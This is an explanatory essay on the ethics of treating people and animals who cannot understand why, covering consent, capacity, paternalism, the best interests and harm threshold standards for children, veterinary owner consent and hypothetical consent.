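# When is it legitimate to help someone who cannot understand why?

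## Acting for someone who cannot understand why

Doctors, vets and parents often have to act on people or animals who cannot understand why. For competent adults, the usual safeguard is consent. The doctor explains the treatment, the patient agrees or refuses, and the doctor must respect that decision. Small children, animals and people in some states of mental illness cannot consent in this way, yet others treat them every day, sometimes by force. Philosophers, lawyers and clinicians disagree about what makes such treatment legitimate, meaning that the person who intervenes is morally entitled to do so.

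An owner brings a cat to a clinic to have a tumour removed. Cats with bad memories of the vet may hide when the carrier comes out and cry on the journey, according to *Tools for the Approach of Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, a veterinary review. *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats* reports that the great majority of dogs and cats show signs of fear during visits. In *What Would Miffy Do?*, Janssens (2024) observes that many animals resist even life-saving treatment because they do not know that cooperating is in their interest.

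A three-year-old who needs an injection may not keep still, so a parent pins her arms while a nurse gives it. *Developing rights-based standards for children having tests, treatments, examinations and interventions* (Bray, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports that adults frequently hold children, especially younger ones, against their will to complete a procedure. *Parents’ and Caregivers’ Experiences of Procedural Holding and Restraint* (Bray, Blamires and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey that gathered accounts of 215 procedures, mostly from Britain, New Zealand and Australia. One parent wrote that a three-year-old was "so upset that I let them hurt her". The child understood that something hurt and that her parent allowed it. The survey cannot show how common such distress is, because the British and New Zealand teams recruited through social media, where parents with strong experiences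 may have been more likely to reply.

The last case is a man in a psychotic episode who believes the hospital staff are poisoning him. He refuses antipsychotic medication, and the staff restrain him and inject it. He can repeat what the psychiatrist told him about the drug, but he believes none of it.

These cases raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the act benefits the patient, whether the intervener is entitled to do it, and whether the patient can tell.

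Whether treatment benefits someone depends on medical evidence and on some view of what makes a life go well. Treatment can benefit a person even when no one is entitled to give it. In a New York case of 1914, Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a surgeon who operates on a sane adult without consent commits an assault, and he made no exception for operations that succeed. A surgeon with valid consent, on the other hand, is entitled to operate even though the operation may go badly and harm the patient. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, distinguishes good done to people with their consent from "good thrust upon them against their will". Someone who thinks that benefit alone entitles people to treat a cat or a toddler therefore has to argue for it.

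Patients also differ in whether they can later judge what was done to them. The cat wakes with a wound and cannot connect it with the months of life it has gained. The man may look back when he is well and judge what the staff did, and the three-year-old may do the same at ten, if she remembers. A patient who can make this judgment can complain or expose someone who abused the power, while a patient who can't must rely on other people to notice.

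### Consent and capacity

Informed consent became a legal and moral doctrine in the second half of the twentieth century, in reaction to doctors and researchers who decided for people without asking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry divides valid consent into four parts: the patient has the capacity to decide, the doctor discloses the relevant information, the patient understands it, and the patient chooses voluntarily. This consent releases the doctor from a duty, such as the duty not to cut the patient. It affects whether the doctor is entitled to operate without changing whether the operation would benefit the patient.

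To have decision-making capacity, a patient must be able to understand the basic facts, appreciate that they apply to her own situation, reason about the options, and express a choice. A patient with locked-in syndrome may have the first three abilities and lack only the last. The man in psychosis understands the facts but does not appreciate that they apply to him. An elderly woman whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet probably had the same problem. She could repeat the diagnosis and the danger, but then talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. Assessors have to distinguish such patients from, for example, a Christian Scientist who disbelieves the doctor because of religious doctrine but has not lost touch with reality.

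A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may be able to decide about a blood test but not about heart surgery, or able to decide in the morning but too drowsy after a dose of medication. The abilities involved come in degrees, but the verdict is yes or no because somebody must have the final say. In keeping with practice, writers on the subject also reject any account that implies most ordinary adults usually lack capacity.

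A diagnosis is not enough to infer that someone lacks capacity either. Vincens Pons, Salvador-Carulla and colleagues (2020), in *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, reviewed thirty studies and found that more than 70% of outpatients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder understood their treatment options. Understanding is only one of the four abilities, and outpatients tend to be less ill than people on a ward, so the figure does not mean that 70% of people with schizophrenia have capacity at any given moment.

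A harder dispute is whether *what* a patient chooses can be evidence that she is incompetent. The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although it helped her before. Her reasoning is consistent with what she now cares about most, but Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent because most reasonable people would judge the choice irrational. Clinicians mostly reject this and look only at how the patient reached the decision. They have a good reason to do so. If refusing beneficial treatment proved incapacity, a doctor's right to treat a patient would depend only on whether the treatment would benefit her, and no patient could validly refuse treatment that would help.

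### Assent, dissent and surrogates

People and animals that cannot give valid consent can still agree, which is called assent, or refuse, which is called dissent. Johnson (2023) argues in *A New Strategy for Animal Research* that assent requires some understanding of what is coming, though writers disagree about how much. Dissent requires none, since an animal can object to pain while it is happening. Johnson also distinguishes assent from acquiescence, which is cooperation without any sign of objection. For example, researchers at Emory University scanned the brains of unrestrained dogs that could leave the scanner at any time, and treated staying as assent. Johnson considers it closer to acquiescence.

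All of these signs need interpreting. A struggling animal may be hungry or may dislike the person holding it, and a prey animal under stress may freeze, which looks like calm. Children's signs can be hard to read too. Bray and colleagues report that international standards define a restraining hold as one that stops a child moving freely against her will while she shows signs of refusal. In a supportive hold, the child agrees or at least shows no such signs, so a child who merely acquiesces can count as supported. They also report that when the drafters consulted a forum of young people in Ireland, the forum found "agreement" problematic and suggested "not being upset or resisting" instead. For very young patients, this is probably the most that anyone can ask. One New Zealand parent described the immunisation of a 15-month-old, who can hardly have understood what a vaccine is for. The nurse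 chatted, played and explained, and the girl cried briefly and then took an interest in some stickers.

A surrogate is a person who decides on behalf of someone without capacity, normally a parent for a child and usually a relative for an adult. A cat's nearest equivalent is its owner, but the legal role is different. *Informed Consent in Veterinary Medicine* (Ashall, Millar and Hobson-West, 2017) points out that the owner's consent protects the owner. A vet who operates without it violates a property right, whereas a doctor in the same position would be assaulting the patient. A doctor also may not use a parent's consent against the child's interests, and a court may have to assess a seriously risky treatment before it goes ahead. No comparable review protects a cat whose devoted owner wants one more operation. However, British vets swear to put animal health and welfare above all else,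 and in an emergency they must act without waiting for the owner's consent, so the profession's duties conflict with the legal basis of veterinary consent.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

Paternalism is interference with someone's choices or liberty for that person's own good. Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a more exact analysis. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

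- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X acts without Y's consent;
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

"Without consent" is broader than "against Y's will" because it also covers people who don't know that anyone is interfering with them. The word "only" in the last condition is strict, so an owner who has a cat neutered to stop it spraying the furniture is not acting paternalistically, even if the cat benefits. Staff who medicate a patient partly to protect other patients are at best a mixed case.

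Soft paternalism interferes with a choice that is not fully the person's own, because the person is confused, misinformed or not choosing freely, while hard paternalism interferes with a choice that is fully the person's own. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes the two by whether the person chose "in a substantially voluntary way". In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, he speaks only Japanese, so a bystander cannot warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist might keep hold of him even then.

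Helping the cat, the child or the man in psychosis is soft paternalism, though it's unclear whether a cat makes choices at all. But in Mill's example, someone can eventually explain to the person why he was stopped from crossing the bridge. That explanation may have to wait weeks for the man in psychosis and years for the child, and the cat will never understand one.

### Four gaps in understanding

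In psychosis, delirium or heavy sedation, the gap in understanding is often *temporary*. Vincens Pons and colleagues found that psychiatric inpatients' capacity improved between admission and discharge. If treatment can wait, the doctor can therefore let the patient decide once they are able to. When treatment is urgent, the doctor still has to consider that the patient will soon be able to resent the hospital for it, and may need its care again.

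Children become more able to understand why as they get older. *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016), a technical report from the American Academy of Pediatrics, describes a process in which parents give permission, children assent, and the child's opinion counts for more as the child matures. English law goes further, and since the *Gillick* case of 1985 a parent's right to decide on treatment for a child under sixteen ends once the child can fully understand the proposal.

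Animals treated by vets, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities, will never be able to understand why they are being helped. People with advanced dementia won't regain that ability either, but they once had capacity and may have left instructions. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still value things, even though they can no longer follow the facts, and that carers should help them pursue what they value now.

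In the *relative* gap, a competent adult who would pass any test of capacity cannot keep up with a far better reasoner. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes bounded from radical versions of this gap. The gap between legislators and central bankers is bounded. Legislators know less about monetary policy, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. The gap becomes radical when the weaker side can no longer evaluate the stronger side independently. It is debatable whether the relative gap belongs with the other three, since here nobody has lost the standing to decide or has yet to gain it.

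The table gives the usual arrangement for each gap. A surrogate using the best interests standard should choose what is best for the affected party, while one using substituted judgement should choose what that party would have chosen.

| Gap | Who decides | By what standard | Can the affected party ever judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary (psychosis) | A surrogate, or clinicians where the law allows | Substituted judgement or best interests, depending on the jurisdiction | Usually, once capacity returns |
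| Closing with age (childhood) | Parents, with a growing say for the child; courts in some disputes | Best interests | Often, years later |
| Permanent (animals, some severe disabilities) | The owner, with a vet's advice; for a person, a surrogate | For animals, largely the owner's own judgement; for people, best interests | Only how it feels, never whether it was worth it |
| Relative (a competent adult and a far better reasoner) | The adult | The adult's own values | In part: visible results, but perhaps not whether another course would have been better |

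### Hidden reasons and reasons beyond reach

People may not understand a reason because nobody has shown it to them, or because they could not understand it even if somebody did. Rost calls the first opacity and the second incomprehensibility.

Opacity can evidently last a long time even when disclosure would remove it. American courts, for example, have used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It is a fairly simple statistical model, but defendants could not inspect it because the developer claimed trade secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not compel disclosure, and it allowed judges to use the scores with mandatory warnings about the tool's limits.

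The cat's operation is an example of incomprehensibility. The vet could explain everything to the cat, including the scan, the biopsy and the survival figures, and it would be just as frightened as before. A 200-page court judgment is merely difficult. As Rost notes, a diligent reader can get through it, because judge and reader share the same kind of mind.

Whether a reason can be understood always depends on who is trying to understand it. The cat cannot understand the reasons for its operation, but its owner easily can, and a second vet can check them. Other adults can likewise check the reasons for the child's injection and the man's medication.

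AI systems may someday act on people for reasons that no human could follow, even if shown every step. Could such a system be entitled to act on a competent adult, and if so, on what grounds? What kind of oversight could compensate when the overseers can't understand the reasons either?

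## The view that benefit is enough

The simplest answer is that a vet is entitled to operate on the cat, or a nurse to inject the child, because the treatment will do the patient enough good. On this view, the benefit has to be real and outweigh the pain and fear that the treatment causes.

The best argument for the view is that requiring understanding would have terrible results. If doctors could treat only patients who understood why, they would have to let a baby with meningitis die rather than give it antibiotics, and vets could not set a dog's broken leg. A consent requirement protects competent adults, but it would deny help to babies, animals and people in psychosis because they understand less, even though they are often the least able to help themselves.

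Existing practice also supports the view. A British vet needs nobody's consent to treat an injured hedgehog that someone brings in. The vet decides what treatment is in the animal's best interest and carries it out, according to *Communication and consent*, guidance from the profession's regulator, the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons. English doctors may likewise give a child life-saving treatment before anyone has consented, as Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023) note in *How should we decide how to treat the child*. If benefit is enough to entitle a vet to treat a hedgehog, the consent of owners and parents must have some other purpose, such as making it more likely that the treatment suits the patient.

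### The best interests standard

In paediatrics, the benefit view takes the form of the best interests standard. *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) quotes two definitions. For the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, the surrogate should act "so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". For Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, the surrogate weighs the patient's interests under each option, subtracts the risks and costs, and picks the option with the highest net benefit. English judges similarly draw up a balance sheet of medical, emotional and other welfare considerations, as Gray, Fox and Hobson-West (2018) explain in *Reconciling Autonomy and Beneficence in Treatment Decision-Making for Companion Animal Patients*.

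Diekema, an American paediatrician, thinks the standard gives too little guidance. Most people agree that a dying child should have a safe and effective treatment, but it is harder to say whether parents who refuse surgery for a cleft lip are acting against the child's interests. When a child has leukaemia, doctors tend to stress the better odds of survival and to underestimate how bad the treatment is.

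Diekema also thinks the standard demands too much. Most children would benefit from a college education, yet nobody forces parents to pay for one. He admits that he puts his own children in the car to fetch a coffee and a video, which exposes them to some risk for his own benefit. A parent who always did what was best for one child would have to neglect the others.

The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, who defends the standard, replies that it never required what is literally best. On her reading, parents must focus on the child and choose wisely among the alternatives, while considering how family members' lives are connected. Diekema answers that this is no longer a best interests standard. In *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, Salter (2026) distinguishes principles that guide parents and doctors in choosing a treatment from principles about when outsiders should overrule them. Applying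 this distinction to the standard resolves some of the disagreement. "Do what is best for the child" is reasonable advice to a parent, but it doesn't follow that the state should step in whenever a parent falls short of it.

### The harm threshold

Diekema proposes that the state should overrule parents only when their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Here the parents are the people whose liberty the state restricts, and the child is the other person. Before the state forces treatment on a child, Diekema wants it to ask:

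- Does the parents' refusal place the child at significant risk of serious harm?
- Is the harm imminent?
- Is the refused treatment necessary to prevent it?
- Does the treatment have proven efficacy?
- Is the treatment itself free of significant risk of serious harm, and is its balance of benefits over burdens significantly better than that of the parents' option?
- Would something less intrusive, and more acceptable to the parents, also prevent the harm?
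- Would the state intervene in all similar cases?
- Would most parents agree that the intervention was reasonable?

The state may intervene only if the answer to the sixth question is no and the answer to all the others is yes. The parents' motives don't matter, so Diekema would treat parents who refuse blood because of their religion the same as parents who fear the blood is contaminated.

Parents often have a range of acceptable choices between the best option for their child and a harmful one. The Australian ethicist Lynn Gillam calls this range the zone of parental discretion, in *The zone of parental discretion* (2016). Its developers give examples in The Conversation's *When parents disagree with doctors on a child's treatment*. Parents may choose a second-best operation that is still very likely to work, but they may not refuse physiotherapy that their child needs in order to walk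 again. Teaching slides from the University of Alberta (2018) add the test of whether overruling the parents would harm the child more than their decision would.

Archard and colleagues, who defend the best interests standard in English law, deny that "harm" is any clearer than "best interests". The philosopher Joel Feinberg, on whom Diekema relies, defines harm as a setback to someone's interests, so a judge must decide what the child's interests are before identifying harm. The judge must then decide how large a setback is "significant". Archard and colleagues also cite two barristers who argue that, under a harm standard, doctors would have to describe loving parents' choices as harmful just to get a hearing.

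In the United States the two camps have moved closer together. Rotermund reports in *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions* that seventeen scholars, including Diekema and Kopelman, agreed on six recommendations in 2023. Under these recommendations, parents should protect their child's health while balancing other obligations, whereas a clinician's main duty is to the child's health. Clinicians should seek state intervention when less restrictive options have failed and the parents' decision either creates a significant risk of serious imminent harm or fails to meet the child's basic interests. English courts have kept the best interests standard. In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby on life support, argued for a harm threshold, and the Court of Appeal rejected it.

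### One refusal under both standards

When Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a transfusion for a child who will die without it, both standards support giving it. Transfusion is effective and carries little risk, so it is best for the child, and refusing it is seriously harmful.

Colin Newmark's case is harder. He was a young boy in Delaware with Burkitt's lymphoma, an aggressive cancer. His chance of survival with chemotherapy was less than 40%, and his parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused it. The state's child protection agency wanted to authorise the treatment anyway.

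A judge applying the best interests standard would compare Colin's prospects with and without chemotherapy. Without it, he would die. With it, he had some chance of a long life, but also a substantial chance of dying after treatment that the Delaware Supreme Court called "extremely risky, toxic and dangerously life-threatening". If his prospects were even slightly better with chemotherapy, the standard, taken literally, would require it.

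Under the harm threshold, the early questions also favour treatment. Diekema estimates that refusal raised Colin's risk of death from 60% to 100%. A delay of more than a few days would have made things worse, and no other treatment had been shown to work. The fifth question is harder, because chemotherapy had to be *significantly* better than the parents' choice and could not itself carry grave risks. A judge who thought it only slightly better would have to leave the decision to the parents.

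The Delaware court did leave the decision to Colin's parents. But it ruled in 1991, long before Diekema published his list, and a judge who gave enough weight to the treatment's toxicity could have reached the same result by asking what was best for Colin. Under either standard, the verdict also depends on how likely the treatment is to work. In 2016 a court in Western Australia ordered chemotherapy for Oshin Kiszko, a six-year-old with brain cancer, against his parents' wishes. A later judgment allowed palliative care because his chance of a cure had fallen, as The Conversation reports.

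The difference between the two standards is clearer when the danger is less immediate. Salter uses the teaching case of Jaylen, a nine-year-old with Crohn's disease whose parents want to try an elimination diet instead of the drug infliximab. No published evidence supports the diet. His doctor fears that the disease will progress and stunt his growth, but agrees that he is in no immediate danger. On the evidence, the drug is better for Jaylen, but under Diekema's second condition the doctor should keep talking to the parents and not yet go to court.

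*The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* (Neefjes, 2023) examines how the choice of standard affects court decisions by comparing English judgments based on best interests with Dutch and German ones based on a harm threshold. Across the three countries, judges overruled parents in 30 of 32 cases about life-saving treatment and in 12 of 14 other cases. The two exceptions in the second group came from courts that used a harm threshold. A German court let deaf parents refuse a cochlear implant for their child, partly because the child would have had to spend many hours away from home learning spoken language. A Dutch court declined to order a kidney transplant for a child who was stable on dialysis, because the main benefit would come in adulthood and the child could decide later. Neefjes thinks an English court would probably have ordered the transplant.

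She concludes that a harm threshold would change few outcomes in England. But her sample contains only reported judgments, mostly in grave cases, so it provides little evidence about disagreements like the one over Jaylen, which families and doctors usually settle in the hospital.

Neefjes finds another difference in cases where parents want treatment to continue and the child can no longer suffer. Keeping such a child on a ventilator may not count as significant harm, so under a harm threshold the case might never reach a judge. Under a best interests test, a judge can still ask whether the ventilator does the child any good. People who think benefit entitles doctors to treat should prefer the best interests test, because on their view doctors lose that entitlement when treatment no longer helps.

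### An owner, a vet and an animal

Veterinary medicine involves the vet, the owner, who consents and pays, and the animal, which no one's consent protects. Under the RCVS guidance, vets must give the owner a range of reasonable options, including euthanasia, with an estimate of the fees. They may not put their own preference above the owner's wishes "other than on exceptional welfare grounds".

The law limits what owners may do. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes them responsible for protecting their animals from pain, injury and disease. But Gray and colleagues point out that civil courts cannot order owners to follow a vet's advice, although they can order parents to follow a doctor's. Prosecutions are also rare. Hiestand (2022) says in *The autonomy principle in companion veterinary medicine* that vets seldom report owners even when an animal has spent weeks with a broken femur, and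 that owners who eventually seek treatment often escape blame.

Hiestand mainly criticises the idea of "owner autonomy". Vets borrowed respect for autonomy from human medicine, where it protects a patient's right to decide what happens to her own body, but an owner who chooses surgery for a cat is deciding what happens to the cat's body. Hiestand therefore considers the phrase a corruption of the principle. It also creates a practical problem, because a vet who thinks of the owner as an autonomous client may not ask whether the decision serves the patient, which a paediatrician would ask about a parent's decision.

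She wants vets to treat owners as proxies and hold them to a best interests standard, with animal welfare as the profession's agreed aim. She also objects to ranking treatments from basic to "gold standard", as though the most elaborate were always the best. She prefers to picture a dartboard with the animal's welfare, given its circumstances, at the centre, so that unnecessary surgery misses the target just as neglect does.

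Ashall and colleagues compare an owner's consent with a patient's consent to donate healthy tissue. The operation harms the donor, but the donor's consent can help to justify that harm. An owner's consent cannot do the same for harm to a cat, because the cat has not agreed to it. The owner's consent makes the operation lawful as far as the owner's property is concerned, but the vet still needs a separate justification for what happens to the animal.

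The British Veterinary Association compares vets with paediatricians, but Ashall and colleagues argue that the comparison holds only if an owner's consent has the same limits as a parent's. Owners could then no longer overrule what is best for the animal, which conflicts with their legal rights and could be expensive for them. Ashall and colleagues suggest that independent bodies might settle disputed cases, as courts do for children.

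Gray and colleagues propose a "middle way". If the options are about equally good for the animal, as with several operations for a torn knee ligament, the owner should choose, and may choose by price. If one option is clearly better or worse for the animal, the vet should steer the discussion towards the animal's best interests while considering what the owner can afford. This suits most consultations, since the vet and owner usually want the same thing. It helps less when they don't, because the vet may argue with an owner who insists on a harmful course, and may refuse to carry it out, but usually cannot impose a better one.

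### Overtreatment and delayed euthanasia

A dog has a terminal illness and a poor quality of life, and the vet thinks euthanasia would be best, but the owner isn't ready. The vet gives palliative care until the owner is ready, and the dog often suffers in the meantime despite good care. Hiestand considers this situation common. The owner may sincerely believe that the extra weeks are for the dog when they are really for the owner.

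Corr, Lund and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cat and dog owners' expectations and attitudes towards advanced veterinary care* that strongly attached owners may pursue treatment that prolongs an animal's life while making it much worse. Vets are not neutral either. Hiestand lists specialisation and commercial success among the causes of overtreatment. James Serpell, a researcher discussed in *Ethical Challenges Posed by Advanced Veterinary Care in Companion Animal Veterinary Practice*, doubts whether vets can judge an animal's welfare without bias when most have been devoted pet owners themselves.

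Other pressures lead to euthanasia that comes too early. In a survey that *Ethical and Practical Considerations Associated with Companion Animal Euthanasia* cites, 93% of North American vets had received a euthanasia request they thought inappropriate. In a separate study of small animal vets, 42% said they had at least once used euthanasia to resolve a difficult case when it may not have been best for the patient. *The Gift* describes a British survey of 58 vets, in which 71% had wanted to refuse a euthanasia but performed it anyway, typically once a year or less. Their reasons included the owner's finances and pressure from clients or employers.

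These surveys count vets who remember at least one such case, so they don't show how many animals die too early. Hiestand gives no figures for delayed euthanasia and appeals instead to what most vets have experienced. The evidence still shows that a loving surrogate with a competent adviser can misjudge benefit in either direction, and that the animal cannot correct them.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

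Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a transfusion for their child may believe they are protecting the child's salvation. A court that orders the transfusion has to reject that belief or leave it out of its assessment of the child's benefit. Neefjes notes that Dutch judges applying the harm threshold may consider only the child's health, while German judges may also consider mental and spiritual well-being. She thinks a Dutch court might therefore have ordered the cochlear implant that the German court did not.

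Hiestand observes that doctors can usually treat preserving life as a shared aim, whereas vets generally don't count death as a harm to an animal's welfare. Some owners disagree with vets about this. *Challenges of the Calgary–Cambridge Consultation Guide in Veterinary Multicultural and Multilingual Scenarios* cites a survey in Hong Kong and mainland China in which 13.9% of pet caregivers rejected euthanasia as a way to end suffering, even in cases such as untreatable pain.

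Archard and colleagues object to leaving the matter to whoever knows the patient best, because knowing a child is different from knowing what is good for the child. Parents know what their daughter likes and fears, but they may not know which treatment works. Love can also mislead them. In a case about life support, an English judge spoke of the effect on parents of "the flattering voice of hope".

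This doesn't make benefit just a matter of opinion. Almost everyone would agree that a blood transfusion that saves a child's life is a benefit and that pointless pain is a harm. In less clear cases, though, "the treatment benefits the patient" often means that the treatment is beneficial by the values of the person deciding.

### Burdens without a purpose

A woman having chemotherapy can tell herself that the nausea will pass and that she is going through it in order to live, while a cat just feels sick. Hiestand points out that even mild treatments may involve transport, handling, confinement and fear, for "patients who cannot understand the purpose of their experience". The same procedure can therefore be a heavier burden for a cat than for its owner. The cat is presumably spared worry about the tumour's future growth, but that does little to relieve its distress during treatment.

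The benefits may need adjusting too. An owner may value six more months for their own sake, while a cat probably has no plans for them. If the months matter to the cat only for how they feel, two bad weeks of treatment need enough good days afterwards to make up for them. Gray and colleagues give the example of a cat with an overactive thyroid, which can be treated with lifelong oral medication. If the cat hates taking it, the vet and owner may reasonably rule that treatment out, however well it controls the disease. A separate dispute is whether a cat's resistance should count for more than the distress it reveals.

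Courts have struggled with a related problem with children who may feel nothing. Pippa Knight was in a persistent vegetative state, and her mother's lawyers argued that treatment could not harm her because she could not suffer. The judge still counted the daily interventions as burdens. Another judge allowed ventilation to continue for Tafida Raqeeb, who had minimal awareness, because its burdens were low.

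Defenders of the benefit view can accommodate all this. They can accept that burdens weigh more when the patient can't see the point of them, and require a larger benefit to justify those burdens.

### A reason to act and the authority to act

The harder objection is that a benefit gives someone a reason to act but not the authority. Suppose a stranger in the waiting room knows that Jaylen would do better on infliximab. She may tell his parents, but she may not take him aside and inject him. If benefit were enough, she would have as much right to treat him as anyone else.

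Archard and colleagues show that the harm threshold doesn't settle who has authority either. Suppose parents and doctors disagree about which of two harmless treatments is better. Whose choice prevails depends on whether one already presumes that parents or doctors should decide. Archard and colleagues also don't think the parents' own autonomy can justify a presumption in their favor, since the child's life is not theirs. Mill complained that people treated a man's children as though they were literally part of him.

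Defenders of the benefit view have a good reply. Perhaps parents have authority because children usually do better when their parents decide. Buchanan and Brock hold that parents have no independent right to choose for their children, and that their claim rests on how well they tend to choose. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift similarly argue that parents should have just those rights over children that it is in the children's interests for them to have. (By the same reasoning, if an AI system reliably chose better than parents, authority might pass to it.)

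This reply saves the view by revising it so that benefit determines who should have the power to decide. The stranger's injection is then wrong even if it would help Jaylen, because a system that let strangers inject children would be bad for children. The revised view also fits the case of the injured hedgehog. No owner or parent has a prior claim to decide for it, and the person who finds it hands it to a vet, who is trained to judge what will help and answers to a regulator.

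## The view that hypothetical consent is needed

Two unconscious patients arrive in an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. One would agree to it if she were awake. The other is a Christian Scientist who would refuse on religious grounds. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. If benefit were enough, the doctor would be equally entitled to treat either patient, yet the cases seem different. Enoch is sure that treating the second patient is more problematic, though not that the doctor must leave her untreated.

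The obvious explanation is that the first patient would have consented and the second would not. On this view, a doctor may treat someone who cannot consent only when that person would agree if they understood the situation.

Much depends on how different the doctor has to imagine the patient being. The first patient only needs to be awake, while the man in psychosis has to be free of the belief that the staff are poisoning him. No cat understands what a tumour is, but the cat would have to understand this to consent.

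### Insurance against one's own failures

Gerald Dworkin defended a version of the view in his original essay on paternalism, in the collection *Morality and the Law*. He begins with a case of real consent, in which Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. The crew may then ignore his pleas. Most people have never given such an order, but Dworkin argues that it would be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" against their own failures, since everyone knows that they are sometimes ignorant, frightened or irrational. On his view, a paternalistic law is acceptable if fully rational people would agree to it as protection.

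Dworkin thinks rational people would agree to protect goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want from life. They would also want protection against dangerous decisions that they could not reverse, such as taking a drug that destroys their ability to reason. He doubts they would accept a complete ban on suicide, but he thinks they would accept an enforced waiting period, because people often decide on suicide in a state of great fear or depression.

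A policy like this gives lawmakers almost unlimited discretion, and rational people know how ignorant or malicious lawmakers can be. Dworkin therefore adds two limits. The authorities must prove what harm they are preventing and how likely it is, and they must choose the least restrictive way of preventing it, even if another way would be cheaper.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as rational. Dworkin discusses a driver who knows the accident statistics but says that fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. He thinks the driver gives inconvenience an irrational weight, and that the driver's other plans and commitments would show this. The argument is much less convincing against a Christian Scientist, who may care more about avoiding "impure substances" than about staying alive. Dworkin warns that a dispute about what rational people would accept may be a disguised dispute about values.

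John Rawls makes a related argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Any of them might turn out to be a child, or become too ill to manage their own affairs, so they would authorise others to act for them in those conditions. They would also require these guardians to follow the person's own settled preferences, so far as these are not irrational. The less a guardian knows about the person, the more the guardian must rely on what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which Rawls thinks people want whatever their other aims.

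### Consent that nobody gave

The standard objection comes from another Dworkin, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that Rawls's hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person. He also mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of wanting to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. The colleague would happily agree if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking.

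According to another objection, hypothetical consent does no work even when it points to the right answer. The first patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about. Those already seem to be good reasons to give her blood. Enoch sets out the argument in steps:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent to it because of certain underlying reasons.
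3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the first four steps for the sake of argument but denies that the fifth follows. Solubility is a similar case. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it is soluble. Likewise, the patient might accept blood because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in any of these cases, what matters is that she would agree.

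He admits that this reply works when the question is what she would say if she were awake or better informed, but may fail when the question is what she would say if she were rational, because that already involves judging which reasons are good. This is a problem for Gerald Dworkin's insurance argument, which depends on what fully rational people would accept.

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent matters when it shows whether a treatment fits the patient's deep commitments, a concern he calls *nonalienation*. He compares the Christian Scientist with an unconscious man who is terrified of needles. Both would refuse the transfusion if they were awake, but Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, who probably regards his fear as a nuisance and would like to be rid of it. The woman's faith is part of who she takes herself to be, so overriding it is closer to an attack on her.

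A second concern, *sovereignty*, is about who has the final say. Enoch's daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments are at stake, but the salt on his food is his decision, even if he might have decided otherwise after reading more about blood pressure. Hypothetical consent can satisfy the first concern but not the second. For the same reason, if someone has refused sex, no claim about what they would have wanted in other circumstances can make it permissible.

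The distinction helps with the man in psychosis. If he values his health and his work when he is well, his psychiatrist has good evidence that medication fits his deeper commitments. But he is awake and refusing, so a guess about what he would want is not enough to justify injecting him. The psychiatrist also needs a separate argument that the man has lost the final say for now, presumably because he lacks capacity.

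### What surrogates know

Hospitals put hypothetical consent into practice through substituted judgement. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the usual order for making decisions. Doctors follow an advance directive if there is one. If not, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, or the patient's best interests if little is known about their preferences. Rawls's guardian proceeds in much the same way.

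Researchers usually test surrogates with imaginary cases. They ask a patient, for instance, whether she would want resuscitation if she were in a coma after a stroke, and separately ask her husband to predict her answer. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Their follow-up paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), adds that surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

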